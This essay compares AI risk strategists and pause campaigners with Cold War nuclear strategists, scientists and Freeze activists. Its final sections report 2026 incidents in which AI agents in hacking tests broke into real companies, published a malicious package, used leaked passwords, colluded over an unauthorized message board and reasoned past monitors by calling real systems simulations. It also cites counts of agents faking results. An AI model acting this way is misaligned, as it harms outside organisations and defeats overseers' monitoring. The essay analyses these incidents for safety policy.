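A strategist like Schelling would help governments manage an AI race, but many AI risk strategists would rather there were no race. In that respect they resemble Kahn's opponents more than Kahn. Several writers have compared someone in AI to a particular Cold War scientist or campaign, but nobody seems to have worked out the comparison with scientists and disarmament campaigners as a whole, so most of the parallels below are new.

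Distinguishing three Cold War roles makes the comparison clearer. Strategists such as Kahn wanted weapons that a president could use, or at least credibly threaten to use. Some of the scientists who had created the bomb warned the public about it and wanted governments to bring it under control. Campaigners wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. People sometimes changed roles, as Ellsberg did when he went from RAND to the protesters.

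### Szilard and the atomic scientists

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and worried about it from the start. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he urged other physicists to stop publishing their results on fission, but a team in Paris published anyway. That summer he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

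The American bomb project grew partly out of that letter, and Szilard worked on it. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Allies knew that German scientists had never come close to building a bomb. Szilard then petitioned President Truman not to use the American bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. About seventy scientists on the project signed, but the petition apparently didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

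After the war the scientists had more success. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put it under a civilian commission instead. They also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They most wanted international control of atomic energy, but they didn't get it because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on inspections or on who would give up what first.

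### Pugwash and the missile defense treaty

The physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the bomb project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building one. He went on to help organize the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. They came as individuals and talked in private, so a Soviet physicist could listen to an argument without committing his government to it.

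Missile defense was one of the scientists' most important subjects. Many officials, especially in Moscow, thought a shield couldn't hurt anybody. American scientists explained at Pugwash why it might. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defense that can stop 150. The defense is nearly useless against a full attack, because 850 missiles get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles, only 200 are left to retaliate, and the defense can stop 150 of those. So a shield can be much more useful to a country that strikes first.

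In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defended sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, since suburban residents had also protested against nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 President Nixon moved the planned system away from the cities.

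Before Haydn Belfield compared his own circle with RAND, he compared AI researchers with the experts behind this treaty. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he treats both as "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and a policy they want adopted. He thought such groups are most persuasive while an issue is new and technical, and warned that this period might be ending for AI.

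### The Nuclear Freeze

Kahn's subject returned to politics under Ronald Reagan. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recalls a defense official who thought the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years and promised, "Everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around." Even Kahn's table of postwar states was less optimistic.

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and one-sided concessions. Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts and won 59 percent of the vote, in places that Reagan carried. Later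 referendums covered about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all of them passed. On June 12, 1982, around a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely describes a coalition that included Catholic bishops, labor unions, retired admirals and balanced-budget hawks.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one that autumn, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the idea. But in 1987 Reagan, who had come to office as a critic of arms control, signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. Laura Reed, who has studied antinuclear activists, credits them with creating a climate in which such agreements became possible. Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's horror of nuclear war are at least as good explanations. The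 Freeze probably made it easier for Reagan to change course, but it's hard to say how much.

### Who has these roles in AI

| Cold War role | Aim | People in a similar position now |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Weapons that a president can use or credibly threaten to use | Aschenbrenner; in part, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
| Warning scientist | Control over something they helped to create | Hinton, Coxon, many AI company employees |
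| Campaigner | An end to building it | Pause AI, Yudkowsky and Soares |

Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of a strategist because he argues for winning first. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want credible threats, but threats against AI projects rather than threats to use AI. RAND's proposals for surviving AI attacks resemble Kahn's civil defense and also belong with the strategists' work.

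Like Rotblat, Coxon left a project that most of his colleagues stayed on, but for a different reason. Rotblat left because the rival had dropped out, while Coxon thought that nobody would drop out.

According to Fortune (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in Utrecht in 2023. The group wants to halt the most advanced AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty against superintelligence. Their supporters' appeal, *March to Stop Superintelligence* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), also points out that countries backed away from building ever larger warheads during the Cold War.

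The comparison with scientists and disarmament campaigners fits a good part of the field better than the comparison with Kahn does. It best fits the people who want to stop AI development, who are also the people critics most often call doomers.

### A freeze for AI

On November 30, 2026, Semafor reported that a group opposed to AI was launching a campaign to freeze its development. The next day Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, wrote in National Review that AI's most dogmatic opponents had settled on the Freeze as their historical model. He recalled Charles Krauthammer's judgment that the original was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." (This is the columnist whose missile arithmetic baffled Cohn.)

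The main strategic objection to a nuclear freeze in the 1980s was that it would preserve a Soviet lead in large land-based missiles and stop the United States from replacing vulnerable weapons with safer ones. In AI, the United States is ahead, so a freeze by both countries would preserve an American lead, and China would have more reason than the United States to call it unfair. The objection about safer replacements still applies, because a freeze on all new models could also block models that were easier to control.

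A freeze would also need inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows whether a new model will be dangerous. A ban on very large datacenters would be much easier to check than a ban on better software, and campaigners will eventually have to choose which they mean by a freeze.

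Campaigners had been borrowing from the Freeze for some months. In September Lovely cited it as the model for stopping what he calls the "Obsoleting Project," the companies' race to replace people with machines. On Obsolete, the website named after his book, he says that studying how the movement changed Reagan's policy helped convince him that AI can be stopped. A group called Irreplaceable organized a national walkout on October 20. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the group says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." This account leaves out the five and a half years in between. In 1983 the United States began putting new missiles into Europe, the Soviets walked out of the arms talks in response, and relations worsened before they improved.

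Time may be the new campaigners' biggest problem. More than seven years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the 1987 treaty. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to build a coalition in 2027, make AI an issue in the 2028 election and have binding federal rules in place by January 1, 2030. If the Metaculus forecasters are right that there is a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2029, there is a fair chance that the rules will come too late. Others are trying a faster route through the courts. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies in November to halt further development.

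The new coalition is also narrower. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and the Women's March, and most are on the political left. It plans to bring in faith leaders but does not yet have supporters comparable to the bishops and admirals.

Irreplaceable makes broader demands than Forsberg, who asked for one thing, and this worries some AI risk strategists. It wants "a say, a stake, and a slowdown," and its organizers mention electric bills, layoffs and children as well as catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears a popular movement of this kind would end up dropping extinction. The best reply to Leicht comes from evidence in the same article. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and a San Francisco protest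 in March 2026 that focused on the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. If those figures are right, a movement about extinction alone has little public support to lose by broadening its demands. The Freeze could campaign on catastrophe more easily because almost everyone already feared nuclear war.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The scientists' petition has a modern counterpart in "Pacing the Frontier," a letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

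Szilard's petitioners opposed what their government was about to do, and the general in charge of the project tried to keep their petition from spreading. The 2026 letter had management's support. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatories, including, as Willison (2026) notes, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That support makes the letter more likely to have an effect but weaker as evidence of dissent. It is also easier to support tools for slowing down than an actual slowdown, since a company can sign and keep its plans unchanged.

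The executives may still have been sincere. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Afterwards Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As the headline suggests, a company that slows down alone mostly hands the lead to its competitors, so it has good reason to go to the government first.

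Employees may not keep their influence for long. Belfield attributed the AI community's early successes largely to its bargaining power, since companies were competing for scarce researchers. In 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it. If AI systems take over AI research, companies will need those researchers less. Szilard was in a similar position when he petitioned Truman, because the bomb was nearly finished and the government could do without him. AI researchers would have more leverage if they made their demands while they could still disrupt the work by leaving.

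### Amodei's middle way

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between building too fast, which would be reckless, and refusing to build, which would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how people build AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to.

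The November essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent AI from continuously improving itself, and the government could hold back training that looked too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause.

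The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. How much this slows them down depends on how fast they are already going. If each generation of models takes six months, a three-month wait stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If automated research has shortened a generation to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to four months and cuts the pace by three quarters. These figures assume that nobody gets useful work done on the next model during the wait, which is too strict. The rule would therefore slow development a little now and a lot in the situation Amodei fears, as a good speed limit should.

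Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that the race is dangerous but objects that Amodei's company is winning it. He was answering the September essay and doesn't want the industry to police itself. The November proposals partly meet this objection by giving power to the government, though a company that will have to obey the rules still wrote the first draft. Campaigners at the digital rights group Fight for the Future take a similar position in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). They accept that AI is dangerous but don't accept its makers as guides to what should be done.

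### Companies that warn and build

Anthropic doesn't fit any of the three roles cleanly. It warns of danger, as the scientists did, and asks for limits, but it is still building AI and doesn't want to stop. It isn't much like Kahn either, since it sells AI and Kahn didn't sell the weapons he wrote about.

Journalists have often compared AI developers to Oppenheimer. In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* (2023), Gardels compared him with Altman, who had wondered whether he had done "something really bad" by releasing ChatGPT. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb, and Gardels worried that Altman might be treated similarly for wanting to cooperate with China, though so far he hasn't been. The comparison works better for Hinton, who left Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work, than for Altman, whose company has gone on to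 build several more models.

The Szilard of 1939 is a closer match for Amodei. He also thought that a terrible technology was possible and that worse people might build it first, so he concluded that his own side had better start. But when Germany surrendered, Szilard could see that his reason for building no longer applied. It's hard to say what event would make that clear to Anthropic, because it has several competitors at home as well as rivals in China. Unlike Amodei, Szilard also had no shares in the organization doing the building. In a survey that Transformer quotes, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

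### Wilson's arms controllers

The experts behind the ABM Treaty may be the closest Cold War precedent for such companies, though an unflattering one. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in his book *Strange Stability* that many of them worked for the weapons establishment. They advised the government and warned the public while representing weapons contractors and military laboratories, as he explains in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Wilson calls them "R&D elites" because they recommended more research and development whatever the question. They dismissed disarmament as utopian, arguing that no one could erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb and that the first country to rearm would have a dangerous advantage. According to Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025), Wilson shows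 that they often steered antiwar debates away from disarmament and toward "strategic stability."

His most striking example is Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who became famous for a *Scientific American* article against missile defense. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a post about the book, recounts that the draft they submitted supported the system the published article opposed, and that the magazine's editors coaxed them into changing it. Both men were also doing paid work for weapons makers.

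Their income doesn't make the argument against missile defense wrong, because the calculation with 1,000 missiles gives the same result whoever pays the person doing it. Wilson's evidence is more relevant to what they left out. An expert who lives on research contracts can sincerely oppose deploying a weapon without ever asking whether anyone should develop it.

Wilson suspects that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites, but calls this a hunch. Matias, who studies the effects of technology on society, suggests more directly that "safety" and "alignment" may now be used as "stability" once was, since whoever defines such a word can use it to steer policy. He also distrusts whistleblowers, who may criticize an industry mildly while continuing to profit from it. That is unfair to Coxon, who resigned, but it's a reasonable worry about executives who sign letters.

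The old conflicts of interest were secret, though, while Anthropic discloses its own in its share prospectus. Disclosure would have helped readers of *Scientific American* in 1968, but it will help less with AI, because people already know that Amodei runs an AI company and still disagree about how far to discount what he says.

### Different faults and different remedies

Someone who compares AI risk strategists with Kahn will worry that they grow used to mass death, trust invented numbers or make people more willing to risk disaster. The remedies for those faults are plainer language and more doubt about the strategists' models. If scientists and campaigners are the better comparison, neither remedy would address the most likely faults.

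A warning can start the race it warns about. Szilard's warning started one in response to a German program that never got close to a bomb. Ben Landau-Taylor makes the harshest version of this charge against the AI safety coalition in Palladium, arguing that the people trying to slow AI down have so far only sped it up. The charge has some merit, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped move OpenAI's founders to start the company. Anyone who warns about AI should therefore consider what a frightened but ambitious listener will do next. People who build because of a rival should also decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, as Rotblat in effect had. Companies could publish those conditions and let an outsider judge whether they have been met.

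One would expect arms controllers to propose limits that spare their own work. The 1972 agreements restricted defenses and froze the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides went on to build missiles with many warheads, the kind that made a first strike look attractive in the calculations Cohn heard. Any AI proposal should be examined for what it leaves companies free to do. Matias wants governments, universities and auditing firms to pay people to test AI systems, as they already do for medicines and cars. He admits that this, too, is an argument for giving money to people like him. Amodei's evaluators would have the same access as employees, but they would be more useful if someone other than the company also paid their salaries.

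Campaigners have a different weakness. Leaders can adopt their language without meeting their demands. Reagan began to speak of a world without nuclear weapons, the Freeze campaign lost momentum, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. Altman and Amodei now talk about pacing AI, and Amodei has written that progress "will still seem fast" after the slowdown. If he is right, nobody outside the companies could tell from the pace of progress whether they had slowed at all. To get more than a change in language, a campaign would have to name a quantity, such as the computing power used in the largest training run, and a date by which it must stop growing.

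## Where the comparison breaks down

Kahn, Szilard and Forsberg disagreed about nearly everything, but they were all dealing with nuclear weapons. AI risk strategists aren't, and this leads to four differences that affect every version of the comparison:

- **Object.** Nuclear weapons existed and had no aims. The AI that strategists fear doesn't exist yet and would act for itself.
- **Aim.** Kahn wanted a nuclear war to be something a country could fight and survive. Most AI risk strategists think there is no acceptable version of losing control of a superintelligence.
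- **Position.** The defense intellectuals advised a government that owned all of the country's bombs. AI risk strategists are donors, company employees and outsiders, and the technology is a commercial product.
- **Evidence.** Physicists had measured what a bomb does, while the case for AI risk rested for a long time on argument.

Pointing to these differences doesn't refute the whole comparison, because each of them blocks some conclusions and leaves others alone.

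### Kahn's doomsday machine

Controlling nuclear weapons means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers, whereas even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War was a rudimentary object with no will of its own.

Kahn invented the best-known version of that device. In an article for the journal *Daedalus*, Kahn (1960) asked readers to suppose that $10 billion would buy a machine that could destroy the earth. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the machine would go off. Khrushchev would know that ordering an attack meant killing himself along with everybody else.

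Kahn then scored the machine against six qualities that a deterrent should have:

| A deterrent should be | How the doomsday machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As well as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Very well, since an enemy can't destroy it and no leader can lose their nerve |
| Persuasive | Very well, since anyone can understand it |
| Cheap | Probably well, compared with ordinary weapons spending |
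| Not prone to accidents | Better than missiles and bombers on alert, though still not well enough |
| Controllable | Badly |

Herman Kahn listed six qualities a deterrent should have. He thought a doomsday machine would probably beat any real weapon on the first five, but he rejected it on the sixth, controllability. If deterrence failed, he wrote, the machine would kill too many people, "and kill them too automatically."

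Kahn would have refused to build a doomsday machine even if it reduced the expected number of deaths. Suppose an ordinary deterrent has a 2 percent chance of failing in a decade, and a failure would kill 150 million people. The expected toll is 3 million deaths. A doomsday machine would have killed all 3 billion people then alive, but if fear of it cut the chance of failure to 0.05 percent, the expected toll would be 1.5 million. Kahn thought the United States and NATO would reluctantly accept a remote possibility of one or two hundred million deaths, but would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion, even if it deterred better. He thought they would sooner consider a weaker deterrent, or even a dangerous degree of unilateral disarmament.

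So Kahn, of all people, had a ceiling. A strategist who says that no benefit could justify a 10 percent risk of extinction is reasoning much as he did. (Kahn never discussed superintelligence, so this application of his argument is new.)

He also thought that putting people in charge of the machine wouldn't make it acceptable. He wrote that nobody would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that kind of power over the entire world. By this standard, an AI that faithfully obeyed one president or chief executive would also be unacceptable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to win the AI race and then use the lead responsibly.

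Kahn's variant, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is even closer to current worries about AI. Americans would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviets were forbidden to do, and a computer that monitored world affairs would blow up the planet at the first violation. The Soviets would rush to publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side's machine. Even without that clash, Kahn thought no one could write rules clear enough to cover every case, so the first difference in interpretation would end the world. AI researchers have similar trouble specifying a goal precisely enough that a machine can't follow the wording in a way that defeats the purpose.

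Kahn's computer would do exactly what its programmers had written, "barring such things as coding errors." Developers don't write a modern AI's behavior line by line. They train the system and then try to find out how it behaves, so unintended behavior, which Kahn treated as a minor exception, is now most of the problem.

Kahn's reasons for thinking that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine don't apply to AI either. He thought the project would be expensive enough to draw scrutiny, and that the United States and the Soviet Union both had too much to lose. The officers and officials he briefed also opposed it. In his book's version of the argument, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he admits he had once worried that "some colonel" would issue a formal requirement for one. Some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, liked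 the idea. Kahn found this disquieting but expected the cost to stop them. Advanced AI is expensive too, but it earns money long before it becomes dangerous, so the cost doesn't stop its developers.

The success of nuclear deterrence doesn't show that AI will be safe, because a warhead is not an agent. Threats between governments, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, can at best influence the people who decide whether to build AI. This difference doesn't affect the claims about patrons and closed communities, because a group can be insular or depend too much on its donors whatever it studies.

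### Planning to survive

Kahn's table of postwar states was part of a larger argument that the West needed to be able to survive a war. In the extracts Wohlstetter collected, Kahn argues that allies must believe they could live through a general war. Otherwise, a credible American threat to start one would be too dangerous to live with, and a threat that wasn't credible would be useless.

Kahn thought arms control could prevent crises and false alarms, stop those that did occur from turning into wars, and limit the damage of a war. AI risk strategists do a lot of work that resembles the first two. The third has hardly any counterpart in the case they fear most, because a superintelligence that had taken control might never give it back. The campaigner Liron Shapira describes rogue AI as irreversible. After a smaller failure, though, an AI company can contain the misbehaving model and learn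 from it.

Kahn asked how many deaths a country could accept as part of a policy. Newman's accusation against him doesn't apply to someone who thinks any loss of control over a superintelligence is unacceptable, because that person isn't asking Kahn's question. Strategists who support building AI carefully accept a chance of disaster, but not the disaster itself.

Kahn asked audiences to choose between two defense systems. One was invulnerable to attack but carried a 1 percent risk of starting a war by accident. The other was safe from accidents, but a clever enemy could defeat it. Most people chose the second. An AI company that accepts some risk of losing control of its AI to beat a rival to the technology has chosen something like the invulnerable system.

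Critics of civil defense argued that shelters might make leaders more willing to risk war, and spending on AI safety could have a similar effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which such spending can raise the overall risk, because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. Given their different aim, AI risk strategists don't make catastrophe itself look tolerable, but some of them may still make the risk of it seem acceptable.

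Even scientists whose results alarm people worry that their research may do harm. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026), the editors ask whether studying limited nuclear wars that might not cause a nuclear winter makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. They also ask whether it is morally acceptable for scientists to study such wars at all. The public asked Kahn the same question, and it apparently comes up whenever someone studies the survivable forms of a danger.

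### One owner and many builders

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in 1949. According to the Modern War Institute, weather planes with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, but some senior officials didn't want to believe it. But inside the United States, the government remained the only owner of nuclear weapons. A RAND analyst could end a bomber program by convincing the Secretary of Defense, since no other American customer would order the bomber.

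If an AI risk strategist persuades one company to change course, several others can still carry on. Anyone can also download many openly released models, and much recent progress builds on them. Manhattan Project scientists, by contrast, worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation."

RAND's staff shared responsibility for American nuclear policy because they advised the people who controlled the weapons. Philosophers and campaigners who write about AI risk control nothing comparable, so they cannot be blamed on the same grounds. Critics have to show that the warnings themselves made things worse, as some argue. The Air Force's influence over RAND is also a limited guide to the influence of AI safety funders, because canceling every AI safety grant would change what people study but would hardly affect what the companies build.

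Strategists who work inside those companies, by contrast, have more control over the technology than Kahn ever had over a bomb. Anthropic gives an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. While training a model called Claude Mythos 5, the company made two versions. It gave only one of them practice tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure.

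The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the range of normal variation. Anthropic's employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the practice tasks made the model lazy, so the company released the second version. It now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake. RAND's strategists did not have to weigh the safety of a weapon against its usefulness to customers.

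### Measured bombs and missing smoke

By 1960 the United States had set off well over a hundred nuclear explosions, and doctors had spent years studying the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kahn could look up how far away a bomb of a given size would knock down houses. When Schell (1982) described a full-scale war, he could draw on what he called a considerable number of excellent studies of the damage. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no comparable evidence when they made their arguments about AI risk.

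Measurements of single bombs turned out to be a poor guide to the effects of a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists began to work this out only in 1982 and 1983, nearly four decades after Hiroshima, and Kahn died a few months before the best-known results came out. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Kahn's estimates of American losses and recovery left out these crop failures, which may kill more people than any other effect of a nuclear war.

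Kahn had been sure that nobody would build a doomsday machine, even inadvertently. In 1982 Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, still denied that the weapons could kill more than a quarter of humanity. But Daniel Ellsberg, in an excerpt from his memoir published by WTTW, says he thinks both superpowers had already built a doomsday machine. Kahn's machine would kill everyone, and RAND's 2025 study judged that soot from a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction, so the arsenals probably don't meet his definition. If Xia's estimate is anywhere near right, though, they could have killed far more than the one or two billion people whose deaths Kahn thought no Western country would knowingly risk.

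The history of nuclear winter weakens the most natural criticism of AI risk strategists, that the defense intellectuals at least had data. The defense intellectuals had good data about parts of a nuclear war but missed a decisive fact about its overall effects. Having little data is still worse. The history of nuclear winter doesn't support any particular estimate of AI risk, and experts can overlook effects that make a risk smaller as easily as effects that make it larger.

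### What happened in 2026

AI risk strategists now have some data too. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. In four cases the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the test. The models then broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

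The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model needed a phone number to sign up for email, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

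Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. About six weeks later it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

The change came partly from resampling, an experiment in which researchers returned to a point in the transcript, edited the evidence shown to the model and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same computer output, without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless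 and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning."

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it kept attacking.

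These cases count against the old complaint that AI risk is only a thought experiment. For twenty years strategists had argued that a capable system might pursue its assigned goal in ways its makers would hate, without any malice. Here several systems did roughly that, and the company that built them hadn't predicted it from its own tests. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, so training can reduce the problem but hasn't removed it. (Anthropic cautions that the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and that the models were right to think they were in a simulation.)

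A faulty test setup was not always to blame. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model also took a series of unauthorized actions there. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the evaluator METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

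### What the incidents don't show about extinction

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, that they worked with other agents or that they tried to hide what they had done. The company had switched off the safeguards included in its public models, as is usual in such tests.

The absence of teamwork doesn't hold in every case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how many OpenAI agents cooperated for several days in the attack on Hugging Face, using a message board that nobody had authorized. But attacking a company together falls far short of aiming to kill everyone.

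The conditions for extinction in RAND's 2025 study are useful for judging what the incidents show. The incidents provide no evidence about whether an AI would aim at extinction or could outlast human society. They do show models entering computer systems without permission, which is relevant to whether an AI could gain control of physical systems, though entering a database is different from controlling a chemical plant.

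The incidents bear most on another of RAND's conditions, whether humans would notice. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Nobody designed the model to fool a monitor, and it doesn't seem to have been trying to.

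An invented example shows how far such evidence should move someone. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance that developers won't be able to control very advanced AI, and thinks the 2026 incidents were three times as likely if they won't be able to as if they will. Her odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. If she also thinks an uncontrollable AI would kill everyone in one case out of five, her p(doom) rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. This large increase comes entirely from her higher estimate that developers will lack control. Her "one in five" estimate still depends on argument, as it did in 2014.

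METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the best outside judgment so far, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The evidence on AI risk is now strong for small failures of control and weak for total ones. The evidence on nuclear war was similarly uneven in 1960, when nuclear strategists had good measurements of single explosions but could only guess at everything that would follow. In this respect, AI risk strategists have become more like them since the spring of 2026.

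### What a poor fit can teach

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons have heard most of these objections before. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found the same differences mentioned repeatedly. AI is software, so inspectors can't easily count it. Private companies lead its development, and it changes very fast. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had left little doubt about the danger of the bomb.

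Hatz argues that the analogy can still be useful, because the works she reviewed use it for three purposes that don't require a close match:

1. **Concepts.** Nuclear strategists worked out ideas such as deterrence and stability, and these help people say exactly how AI is different.
2. **Warnings.** The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage can expect the same reception.
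3. **Imagination.** Serious people once proposed that nations give up the bomb to an international body, which makes equally bold ideas about AI easier to discuss.

Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Working out why such an agency would struggle with software led some of them to a better idea, tracking advanced chips. Only a few companies make these chips, so regulators could control them much as they control uranium. The comparison is still loose, because chips aren't radioactive and others can freely copy a trained model once it is released.

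Hatz is right that differences can be informative, but her argument makes it rather hard to show that the analogy is unhelpful, because a similarity means a policy transfers and a difference counts as a lesson. Lessons drawn from differences rest mostly on facts about AI. You don't need nuclear history to know that software is hard to count, though the history may have prompted someone to ask. Her sample also favors the analogy, because she included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations, and people who think the comparison is pointless mostly don't write those.

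Her review is about the two technologies, but the same method works on the two groups of experts. In the case of the missile gap, the government that kept the secret estimates also owned the satellites that corrected them. AI companies now hold the secrets, and satellites can't photograph a training run, so a similar correction depends on people the companies let in. OpenAI allowed Wijk and his two colleagues to work on its premises for a total of six days. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

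### Nuclear winter as the model

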